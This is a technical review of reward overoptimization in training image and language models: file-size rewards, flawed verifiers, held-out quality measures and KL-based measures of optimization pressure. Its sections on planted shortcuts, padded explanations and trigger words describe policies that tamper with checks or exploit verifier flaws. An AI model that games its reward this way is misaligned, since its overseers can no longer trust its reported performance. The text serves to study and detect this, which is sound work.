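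The comparison shows why equal numbers of queries do not mean equal optimization pressure. If a method still produces good pictures of tigers after 50,000 images, it may do less damage for the same change in file size, or it may just have changed the file size less. Comparing image quality at equal file sizes would show which is true.

### The same method with learned rewards

The paper also includes runs on rewards from human judgements. The LAION aesthetics predictor is a linear model on top of CLIP, a network that represents images and texts as vectors in a common space. Its developers fitted it to 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. Black and colleagues used the predictor as the reward and the names of 45 common animals as prompts, and the policy shifted from producing naturalistic pictures to producing artistic drawings.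 The new style carried over to animals outside the training list and, less strongly, to everyday objects.

The published scores for these runs were unreliable because the aesthetic reward had a bug. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) reports corrected results obtained from the original researchers, in which DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries. A bug like this is harder to notice in a learned reward than in a file size, because anyone can save an image and check its size in bytes.

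Another run rewarded images for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", as judged by the same vision-language model as in the written-number exploit. Nearly all its images became more cartoon-like, which no one had asked for. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human activities may appear mostly as cartoons in the original training data, or that the judging model may recognize simple cartoons more easily. Their experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. In the file-size runs, by contrast, the encoder's formula explains why removing a background increases the reward.

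The paper comes closest to measuring overoptimization in a run where the aesthetic score for the prompt "four wolves in the park" began to drop. The training reward was ImageReward, which is learned from human preferences between images. For this run only, Black and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. They trained one model on four prompts, which tested colour, number, composition and location, and reported a decline within 25,000 queries only for the wolves. They did not consider the overoptimization severe, and the images at 20,000 queries were still high quality.

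The result is hard to generalize from. If the prompts came up equally often, each had about 6,000 images by then, nearly 50 times as many as each animal gets in a file-size run of 50,000 images. The wolves prompt was also the only one about number, so the decline might reflect the difficulty of drawing exactly four animals rather than a general weakness of the reward.

### A differentiable substitute for file size

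Clark and colleagues introduced Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), which calculates how the reward would change with each pixel and passes this gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the network's weights. The gradient gives much more information per image than a single score. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO. It worked best when it passed gradients back through only the last few denoising steps, or just the last one, because the gradients grew out of control over all 50.

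DRaFT needs a reward with a useful derivative, and the number of bytes has none. Clark and colleagues therefore rebuilt JPEG compression and decompression in a differentiable form and rewarded images that survive the process unchanged:

r(x₀) = −‖x₀ − d(c(x₀))‖²

In this formula, c compresses the image at a fixed ratio of four to one, and d decompresses it. The best score is zero, which a single-colour image essentially reaches. Reversing the sign rewards images that JPEG reproduces badly.

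The substitute has the same extremes as file size but can rank the images in between differently. A wave pattern whose weight is exactly ten quantization steps takes up space in the file but adds no error, because rounding leaves it unchanged. A faint texture that rounds to zero adds some error but takes up almost no space. DRaFT's results therefore concern compressibility in a broad sense, and its reward is not comparable to a file size in kilobytes.

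The pictures nevertheless changed in much the same way. Training for compressibility produced uniform backgrounds and soft, simple animals. Training for incompressibility filled the animal and the background with fine detail, and when it went too far, strong texture covered the image and its meaning was lost. One of these images shows an octopus with more than eight arms. Extra arms add edges, so this error may directly increase the reward, and a general score for image quality could easily miss it.

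The two algorithms are very different but damaged pictures in similar ways, which suggests that the damage comes mainly from the objective. The evidence is limited because both groups started from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and neither reported a measure of quality for its compression runs.

### Detecting damage with held-out measures

A held-out measure is one that the experimenter records but does not train on. Since the DDPO and DRaFT experiments, researchers have come to rely on several of these, and three are common. CLIPScore compares CLIP's vector for the image with its vector for the prompt. ImageReward, when it is not the training reward, estimates whether people would like the image as an answer to the prompt. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. It passes both sets through an image-recognition network, calculates the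 mean m and covariance S of the resulting features, and combines them:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 to score highly on the aesthetic predictor and used CLIPScore and ImageReward to detect overoptimization. The paper's method, DAV, searches for high-scoring images during denoising and then trains the policy to imitate them. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

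| Model | Aesthetic score (trained on) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.40 (0.01) | 0.90 (0.01) |
| DDPO | 6.83 (0.16) | 0.27 (1.01) |
| DRaFT | 7.22 (0.22) | 0.19 (0.64) |
| DAV | 8.04 (0.07) | 0.95 (0.21) |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 (0.04) | 1.13 (0.04) |

The DDPO and DRaFT rows come from the last checkpoint before the images collapsed, much the same rule that Black and colleagues applied by hand. Average ImageReward had already dropped by about 0.6 or 0.7 by then, so a checkpoint that passes this rule may still be much worse than the original model. However, the seeds varied so much that one bad run could account for most of the drop. The DAV rows show that the aesthetic score can rise without lowering ImageReward. No training method could do this for ever-smaller files, because that objective conflicts with image quality.

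Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained a fast image model to match the pictures of a slower one. In one run, they also subtracted each picture's JPEG size at quality 95 from the reward, in units of 100 kilobytes and with a weight of 2. The pictures lost fine detail and moved toward large, dark areas of nearly constant colour, even though the rest of the reward favoured the slower model's images. The evidence comes from two prompts with fixed seeds, and the researchers say it does not show how much the reward reduced image quality.

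They did use FID in their main experiments, which had no file-size term. The reward kept rising after the images had stopped improving, so they used FID on a separate set of prompts to decide how long to train. The Stable Diffusion runs lasted 20 passes, or epochs. When they extended one run to 50 epochs, artifacts that the reward did not penalize had appeared by epoch 35.

The three measures respond to different kinds of damage. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on 14 different rewards and found FID values from 26.4 to 30.1, while CLIPScore stayed between 0.304 and 0.306. Images can therefore match their prompts equally well but differ in quality. If a model were trained to produce small files, FID would probably worsen as soon as the backgrounds disappeared, because real photographs have backgrounds. CLIPScore for "tiger" might hardly change until the tiger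 was difficult to recognize. Recording both scores would help show when each kind of damage began.

FID also depends on the number of images and on which real images are used for comparison. One unmodified model scored 13.7 in tests by Tighkhorshid and colleagues and 1.4 in its original publication, so FID values are comparable only if they were computed with the same procedure.

Held-out measures can share the weaknesses of the reward. The aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore both depend on CLIP, so a policy that exploits a flaw in CLIP's vectors might raise both scores. When Clark and colleagues trained directly on CLIP similarity, the similarity rose, but the images got worse after many steps.

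For animal prompts, the experimenter could also use an image classifier to identify the animal, though its labels may be unreliable. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues rewarded images that a classifier would assign to the wrong animal. When the target was a cat, the policy kept the original animal's shape but gave it a catlike texture. A classifier that relies on texture could stop recognizing smoothed tigers that people still recognize easily. A sample of human judgements would reveal this error.

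The image models of 2023 are outdated, and even the more recent experiments described here used Stable Diffusion v1.5 for their file-size runs. Newer models may keep an animal recognizable at much smaller file sizes, or lose it after a different number of queries, but we can't predict this from the old training curves. Blank images and noise are still the extremes of file size, because those extremes depend on the encoder rather than the image model.

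### A correct score and a missing goal

File size is always measured correctly in these experiments. A blank image does have a small file, so a more accurate byte count would not change its score. In the written-number exploit, by contrast, the judging model misread the picture, and a better judge would have given it a lower score.

The experimenters also wanted a recognizable animal, but they specified it only in the prompt. The reward depends on the image alone, so the same blank field is optimal for all 398 prompts. At the start, the policy draws a tiger for "tiger" because the reference model did. The tiger takes up more bytes than an empty background, so the policy learns to leave it out.

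## Building a known gap between the reward and the goal

A file-size reward doesn't specify the goal, so nobody can calculate how much of the tiger was lost in making the file smaller. To measure that loss exactly, an experimenter can write a program that computes the true reward, copy it, and break the copy in one known way. The policy trains on the broken copy, but both programs score every rollout. The experimenter then knows how far apart the two rewards are for each output and which flaw caused the difference.

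Suppose the policy must name the five ingredients of a dish in as few words as possible. The true reward is the share of ingredients named, minus 0.01 per word, and the broken copy keeps only the word penalty. An answer that names all five in ten words has a true reward of 0.90 but scores −0.10 on the copy. An empty answer scores 0 on both, so the copy favours it. The logs show when the policy begins to drop ingredients, and a control run on the true reward shows what the same training would have achieved without the flaw. A learned model can also serve as the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' work, but its errors then affect the measurement.

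Another option is to plant a shortcut and count how often models take it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses arithmetic puzzles in which a model earns the proxy reward either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the check, while a separate program records whether the arithmetic is right. Only two of the eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to tamper. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reused the puzzles, with some tampering in the demonstrations, and a policy trained only on the proxy quickly learned the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) placed detectable shortcuts in text games and tested already trained models, most of which used the shortcuts more often as the games got harder. Planted shortcuts are suited to studying misconduct that either happens or doesn't, and they resemble real problems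 with coding agents. A degraded reward is better for studying gradual damage, where each output is a little worse than it should be. Leaving the goal unstated takes the least preparation and allows for surprises, but the experimenter has to find a measure of damage afterwards.

### An exact true reward for explanations

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) applies the degraded-copy design to explanations of access decisions. Software that controls access to email or cloud servers often uses an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request determines whether the software allows or blocks it. Engineers call this list an access policy, but "rule list" avoids confusion with the policy in training. Each request in the study has ten features, such as the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials.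 The features combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out every decision in advance.

The model receives a request, the rule list and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A fixed program extracts the features that the explanation cites, and a second program determines which features actually mattered. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision, whatever the other features' values are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so the program can find every minimal sufficient reason for every decision.

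For example, suppose a list has a single rule, which blocks messages that contain credentials and go to a public website. The only minimal sufficient reason for blocking a message is then the credentials together with the destination. The sender may also be an intern with previous violations, but that doesn't affect the decision.

Let E be the set of cited features, M a minimal sufficient reason, and U the union of all such reasons for the decision. The true reward is based on three quantities:

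precision P = |E ∩ U| / |E|

recall R = the largest value of |E ∩ M| / |M| over all M

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision falls when an explanation cites irrelevant features, and recall falls when it omits relevant ones. F1 is high only if both are high. The true reward is F1 minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. In the one-rule example, an explanation that cites only the credentials has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. One that cites all ten features has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.33.

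The calculation is exact once the program has a list of cited features. Extracting that list from prose relies on phrase matching, which Arunkumar and colleagues checked against a language model but not against human readers.

### Seven ways to degrade the reward

The researchers then made seven flawed verifiers. Each has one flaw of a kind that developers might introduce when they build a reward.

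| Verifier | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons |
| Sufficiency | Scores how far the cited features settle the decision, with no cost for irrelevant ones |
| Recall-only | Uses recall without precision |
| Extraction noise | Randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell apart the features within a group |
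| Outdated rules | Computes the reasons from a rule list with one rule missing |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to extract the cited features |

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues audited the verifiers to see which would rank explanations wrongly. Their main measure, the selection error, is how often a verifier gives the higher score to the worse text in a pair with different true rewards. A tie counts as half an error.

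In the one-rule example, suppose half of all possible requests contain credentials, a quarter go to a public website, and the two are independent. The sufficiency score is the share that the rule blocks among requests with the cited feature values.

| Explanation of a blocked message | True reward | Sufficiency | Outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites credentials and destination | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
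| Cites credentials only | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cites all ten features | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Gives the decision without reasons | 0.00 | 0.125 | 1 |

Four explanations make six pairs. The sufficiency verifier ranks four pairs correctly. It gives the same score to the complete explanation and the one that cites everything, which counts as half an error, and it scores the one that cites everything higher than the one that cites only the credentials, which counts as a full error. Its selection error is 1.5/6, or 0.25. The outcome-only verifier ties all six pairs, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as random choice.

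Advantages are calculated relative to the group, so a verifier that scores every explanation 0.2 too low does no harm, but a verifier that ranks a worse explanation above a better one makes training reinforce the worse explanation.

For the audit, Arunkumar and colleagues took 60 requests and generated explanations with known citations. Some were complete, and others were partial, padded, without reasons, wrong about the decision, or based only on irrelevant features. The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, the sufficiency verifier 0.208 and the recall-only verifier 0.132. Removing one important rule changed 10.1% of the 124,416 decisions, yet the verifier using the resulting outdated list had a selection error of only 0.042. A verifier can therefore be wrong about many cases and still rank explanations well.

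The audit also records the average difference between the verifier's score and the true reward. A verifier that scores too high on average is optimistic, and one that scores too low is pessimistic.

### What each flaw did in training

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open language model already fine-tuned to write such explanations. Each run used 12 rule lists and lasted 150 steps, with eight explanations per step. The researchers tested the model on 96 requests from four other lists. Its true reward was 0.731 before training. Two control runs on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871.

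The table shows each verifier's results, with two values where there were two runs. The selection errors come from a second audit on requests from the training lists, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Training verifier | Selection error | Average bias | Final true reward | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
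| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

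With the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The first run showed overoptimization: the proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation of a blocked email cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier gave it a perfect score. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 while the average length fell from 65 words to 57, so a check on length would not have detected the padding. The recall-only verifier, which also does not penalize irrelevant features, had the same effect.

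In the first sufficiency run, the policy ended 0.064 below its own starting point and 0.204 below the average control. Most of the 0.204 gap is improvement the policy missed rather than ability it lost. Arunkumar and colleagues measure damage against the control, here and in the rest of their results.

The outcome-only run saturated because the prompt already contains the decision, so almost every explanation stated it correctly and earned the top score. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight rewards were equal, and the policy learned nothing from those steps. Its final true reward of 0.714 is within measurement error of its starting value.

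Noise on the cited features weakened the learning signal but never removed it. At 15% noise per feature, about 80% of explanations have at least one wrong feature, since 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80. The noisy runs ended about as low as the padded ones, but the verifier's scores were even lower, so the runs didn't look successful. In the padded runs, someone who saw only the proxy would have thought training had gone almost perfectly.

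The harm from noise also depends partly on the optimizer. Under an earlier training recipe, with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of the gradient, the true reward at 15% noise collapsed to 0.083. With the same recipe, a control run on the exact reward also collapsed, to 0.401, so noise was not the only cause.

The coarse categories, outdated rules and language-model judge all ranked most explanations correctly and did little or no harm, although one of the coarse runs ended slightly further below the control average than the researchers had predicted. They had also expected the policy to exploit the judge, which used Claude Haiku, a small commercial model. At the start of training, the judge gave the policy's explanations an average of 0.884, when their true reward was 0.731. The audit suggested that the policy would not exploit the judge, and the run ended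 level with the controls. This is encouraging for judges that pass an audit, but it is only one run with one judge.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarized the runs in a formula:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here, s is the selection error and u is the share of steps with a learning signal. The coefficient β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.207, and the measured damage was 0.204. However, the researchers fitted the coefficients to the same 13 runs that the formula describes, so the formula needed a test on new runs.

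### A second implementation and real access rules

They rewrote the training program in a different framework, PyTorch, and ran it in eight more configurations. These varied the model, the initial fine-tuning, the numerical precision and the number of trainable weights. The second model was Phi-3.5-mini, another small open model.

The sufficiency verifier again did damage in all ten PyTorch comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The policy cited more features each time. Recall-only did more damage than sufficiency (0.122 versus 0.083 in otherwise matching runs). The outcome-only reward saturated again, and the outdated rules and coarse categories still did almost no harm.

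The damage from the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.218 in the original runs but ranged from only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The coefficients in the formula fell to 0.565 for optimistic verifiers and 0.175 for pessimistic ones. Arunkumar and colleagues found that neither the number of trainable weights nor the numerical precision explained the difference. Within the new runs, giving Phi-3.5-mini more initial fine-tuning raised the damage from 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087, so a policy may need some skill at the task before it can exploit the flaw.

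The same team wrote both implementations, so this is not an independent replication. Still, it makes the order of the verifiers more credible than any prediction of how much a given flaw will reduce the true reward.

The researchers also tested the trained models on real access rules. They converted 14 public policies into a form their program could check exactly, and used 80 requests from five of those policies. The models had trained only on artificial rule lists.

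The model trained on sufficiency still padded its explanations. Its recall was 0.965, because it cited nearly every feature, and its precision was 0.702, among the lowest of the six models. Yet its F1 was the highest at 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward. The differences in F1 were within the margin of error, but an experimenter looking only at F1 would have seen no sign of damage.

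Several of the real policies have few features, so padding carries little penalty. If two of three features matter, citing all three gives a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. The true reward in training was based on F1, which exposed the padding there but can favour padding on shorter lists. Even an exact true reward reflects a choice about what counts as good, so recording its components separately is useful.

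Arunkumar and colleagues also tried training directly on the real policies, but the task was too easy. The untrained model already scored 0.759, and the control had no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps. None of the damage they measured there was distinguishable from zero.

### Random and systematic errors

Much of the research on flawed verifiers uses pass/fail rewards, where the verifier can either accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) also distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors occur with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right. Systematic errors depend on something in the question or answer, such as a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error by producing that word, but it has no such way to trigger random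 errors.

Researchers trained small language models on sums with several decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer, and added one kind of error to the verifier at a time. After training with a perfect verifier, Qwen3-1.7B answered 85.6% of the questions correctly. When the verifier randomly accepted half of all wrong answers, accuracy was still 82.2%. It fell to 64.3% when the verifier accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", and to 0.6% when it accepted every answer containing "python".

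The two words had such different effects because they came with different ways of answering. The policy trained with "Certainly" usually put the word at the start of otherwise normal working. The policy trained with "python" wrote something resembling a computer program and then made up its output, so training on that word reinforced a way of answering that produced wrong results.

To predict such effects, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

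C(t) = the average true advantage of the outputs that contain t

Suppose two of four answers are correct, so the four true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones, C(t) is −1/3. The researchers tested about 50 three-word phrases as triggers in separate experiments. Common phrases with a negative value tended to make training collapse, while common phrases with a positive value made it level off too early. Rare phrases with a negative value usually died out before the policy could exploit them.

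The overall error rate did not predict these results. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side. In another, it accepted them only on one side, which halved the range of accepted errors, but the policy ended up worse.

Systematic false negatives were less harmful than systematic false positives. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Training took longer, but Qwen could avoid the false rejections without giving wrong answers.

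Egashira and colleagues also tried a flaw based on length, in which the verifier accepted any wrong answer whose length was within a given range. In most cases the policy exploited the flaw only partly, and training was just slower. The harm was greatest for a range around 300 tokens, about the length that answers reached under a perfect verifier. The policy's answers were already close to that length, so it had little to learn before it could exploit the flaw.

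### Why studies of noisy verifiers disagree

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that random errors change the speed of learning but not its result. With pass/fail rewards, a right answer earns on average 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

With both error rates at 20%, J is 0.6. Right answers still earn more on average, so training still moves towards them, but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers earn more on average. Rad and colleagues predict that the final result stays the same, but they assume unlimited training and no KL penalty. A KL penalty changes the result because noise shrinks the reward advantage of right answers while the penalty for drift stays the same.

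Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a similarly optimistic conclusion for programming problems. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results of an entire group of rollouts at once. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

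At p = 0.2, the signal is 60% of its normal size but still points in the right direction. At all tested rates up to 20%, the trained model's average reward on held-out problems stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result. The uncertainty was larger than one point, though, and at 20% the loss could have been as much as 2.9 points.

Errors that differ within a group do more harm because they change which rollouts look best. When Plesner and colleagues independently reversed each test result with 10% probability, the final reward was 0.852, compared with 0.884 without noise, although they ran the noisy setting only twice. The 15% noise in the access-rule experiment was harsher still because it applied to each of ten features and so affected about 80% of explanations. It is therefore not comparable to reversing 15% of groups.

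Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they say their controlled experiments do not cover persistent flaws in a verifier. But they also trained one policy with a small language model as the judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the reward from real tests peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652. With a larger judge, the final reward was 0.869. The title's claim therefore holds for some imperfect verifiers but not for every judge the team tried.

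Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a less optimistic result in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They added random errors to the rewards for school mathematics problems and varied the number of rollouts per prompt. More rollouts improved accuracy, but it remained below that of runs with a perfect verifier and the same number of rollouts. Extra rollouts could make up for the noise when the noise-free run had fewer. In many cases, a noisy run with 64 rollouts per prompt beat a noise-free run with four.

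These runs made one pass through the data and used a KL penalty, so they do not meet the conditions of Rad and colleagues' prediction. In a run of limited length, slower learning can also look like a lower limit.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but their evidence is weak. They ran each setting once and fitted a formula to the results. For the larger of their two models, the formula predicts that rejecting 27% of right answers would raise accuracy by about eight percentage points if there were no false positives. For the smaller model, it predicts that a 30% false positive rate would lower accuracy by about six points, and the same false negative rate by only two. Rad and colleagues found false positives somewhat more harmful at equal J. If the errors are random, their type may matter less than either comparison suggests, because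 neither type gives the policy anything to exploit.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the frequency of an error matters less than whether the policy can exploit it. Random errors usually just delay learning, though they lower the final result when training is short or includes a KL penalty. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger can stop improvement or reverse it. This distinction resolves most of the apparent contradictions among the studies, but the evidence comes from a narrow set of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family.

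Error rates do not predict damage, and Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as a solution. It is a better measure because it tests rankings, but it is not enough alone. The recall-only verifier and the 15% noise had almost the same selection error (0.193 and 0.192), yet in matching runs of the second implementation, the recall-only verifier caused damage of 0.122 and the noise only 0.018. The policy could raise its recall-only score by citing more features, but it could not control the noise.

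An audit can also find only the flaws that its test texts trigger. The researchers detected the weakness to padding because they had included padded explanations. An audit of the arithmetic verifier would have missed the "python" flaw unless some of the answers contained that word. That flaw was harmless when Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction-tuned model, which never wrote "python" during training and learned as if the verifier were perfect. An audit should therefore include both samples from the reference model and texts designed to expose suspected flaws. The experimenter should repeat it on new samples as the policy changes.

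## Measuring how much pressure has been applied

An experimenter who wants to plot the true reward over a run, or decide when to repeat an audit, needs a measure of how far training has pushed the policy. The five common measures are training steps, reward queries, proxy gain, KL divergence and, for best-of-n sampling, the number n. They can rank the same two runs differently.

### Steps, queries and proxy gain

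Training steps are easy to record but hard to compare, because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate, the batch and the reward. In *GRPO-Guard* (2025), an image model trained with Flow-GRPO took 1,860 steps to score 0.94 on GenEval but 480 to score 0.94 on rendering text. Some steps have no effect. In the outcome-only run of Arunkumar and colleagues, 137 of 150 steps had no learning signal, so a plot against steps would spread the effect of 13 updates across all 150.

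The number of reward queries is the number of times the verifier scores an output. It is a good measure of the resources used for scoring, especially when each score requires a large model or a person. But a query in a saturated group, like the training step it belongs to, adds no optimization pressure.

Proxy gain, the rise in the average proxy reward since the start of training, is closer to what the experimenter wants to know. With a programmatic objective, it also has natural units, such as kilobytes or words. However, it stops rising at saturation even though the policy may continue to drift, and two runs with the same gain can differ in how much damage they do. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports two runs that trained an image model on GenEval, one with a KL penalty and one without. Both scored 0.93 after 3,300 steps, so the pressure was equal whether measured by steps or by proxy gain. On a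 separate set of prompts, the run with the penalty did significantly better on most other rewards.

### Measuring KL divergence in practice

KL divergence does not depend on the units of the reward. For a language model, the log-probability difference for an answer is the sum of the differences for its tokens, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Individual differences are often negative, which makes estimates from small samples noisy. GRPO instead uses r − log r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. It has the same average but is never negative.

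Total drift depends on length. At 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer has drifted by 2 nats and a 50-token answer by 1. In an experiment on text length, the total can fall while the drift per token rises if answers get shorter, so both are worth recording.

For image models, Liu and colleagues use an exact formula for each denoising step. The policy and the reference model propose means m and m_ref for the next image, and the sampler adds normal noise with standard deviation s:

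KL per step = ‖m − m_ref‖² / (2s²)

The sum over the steps measures the drift of the whole denoising path. This can be larger than the drift of the finished images, because different paths can lead to the same image. The sum also depends on the sampler. If the difference between the means stays the same, doubling the noise's standard deviation divides the sum by four. Nats from an image run are therefore not comparable with nats from a text run, or even with nats from an image run that used a different noise setting.

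Behaviour can also change a lot when the divergence is small. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes training in which the reward depends only on whether a model's final answer matches the majority of its samples. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, so changing the final answer adds much less to it than changing the reasoning that leads to that answer. If the reference model would give a certain final answer 10% of the time, a policy that always gives it diverges by only 2.3 nats, even if every answer is now wrong.

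### The divergence of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's weights alone. It draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so n sets the pressure directly. The corresponding KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Replace each output's proxy reward with its rank u, the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. Under the reference model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such values has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u under that density is −1/n. Therefore

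KL = E[log(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Neither the reward nor the model appears in the formula.

The calculation assumes that no two outputs tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n is, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most make the good output certain.

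Many programmatic objectives are pass/fail. If the reference model passes with probability p and the sampler breaks ties at random, best-of-n passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the passing outputs keep their relative frequencies. As n grows, the KL divergence from the reference model levels off at log(1/p).

| n | Formula (no ties) | Pass/fail, 50% pass | Pass/fail, 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
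| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

If answers of exactly 50 words are rewarded, the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, but the policy may have moved by only 2.3 nats. The formula is accurate for file sizes, where ties are rare.

The true reward at a given n can be estimated from a single set of N outputs, without repeating the whole procedure many times. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes an estimator that ranks the outputs by proxy reward from worst to best, then averages the true reward of the highest-ranked output in every subset of size n. The output with rank i is the highest-ranked in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C counts combinations, and that share is its weight in the average. With N = 4 and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The same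 outputs can be used for every n up to N.

### The scaling laws of 2022

Gao and colleagues used both best-of-n and reinforcement learning to measure how the true reward changes with KL divergence. In place of human annotators, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and held back 10% of the pairs for validation. On the rest, they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO in the reinforcement learning runs, and scored the results with the gold model.

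In most settings the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL and the reference model's average score set to zero, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues did not expect it to hold for very small d.

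"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is much better evidence than a good fit to old data. The paper reports no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies gave a higher peak gold score and a slower decline after it, and in reinforcement learning only β had to change with proxy size. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

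The gold score peaked and declined at far smaller KL divergences in best-of-n than in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain to match best-of-n's gold score and then peaked at a higher gold score. They concluded that KL is a good measure of pressure within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods.

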